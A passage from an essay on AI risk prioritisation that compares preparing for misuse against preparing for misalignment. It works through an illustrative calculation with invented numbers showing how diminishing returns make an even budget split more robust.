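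The two mistakes also differ in how easily people could recover from them. The essay *alignment is not all you need* suggests that society can meet most misuse threats with methods it already has, such as efforts against bioterrorism and better cybersecurity, while researchers still don't know how to solve misalignment after years of work. This is too optimistic about engineered pandemics, for which stockpiles and vaccine factories take years to build. Still, a government can order more respirators once it sees the need, whereas a solution to misalignment would first have to be discovered.

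A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how confident one would have to be that misuse is the only risk to prepare only for misuse. Suppose each real danger has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody works on it. Spending half the budget on a danger cuts that chance to 6 percent, but spending all of it cuts the chance only to 5 percent, because people do the most useful work first.

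If misuse is the only danger, spending the whole budget on it leaves a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent for an even split. If misalignment is also a danger, the risk is about 15 percent with everything spent on misuse and about 12 percent with an even split. Concentrating on misuse therefore lowers the risk by one percentage point in the first case and raises it by three in the second, so it makes sense only if the chance that misalignment is real is below 25 percent. If a catastrophe from misalignment would be ten times as bad, that chance would have to be below 2.5 percent. Spending everything on misalignment is worse than an even split in both cases, leaving a risk of 10 percent if misuse is the only danger and 15 percent if both are real.

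The result depends heavily on diminishing returns. If the second half of the budget reduced the risk as much as the first, from 6 percent to 2, both plans would leave a total risk of 12 percent when both dangers are real and equally bad, so concentrating on misuse would do no worse even if misuse were not the only risk. Money spent on weight security or on monitoring AI agents also helps against both dangers, so a wrong guess does less harm.
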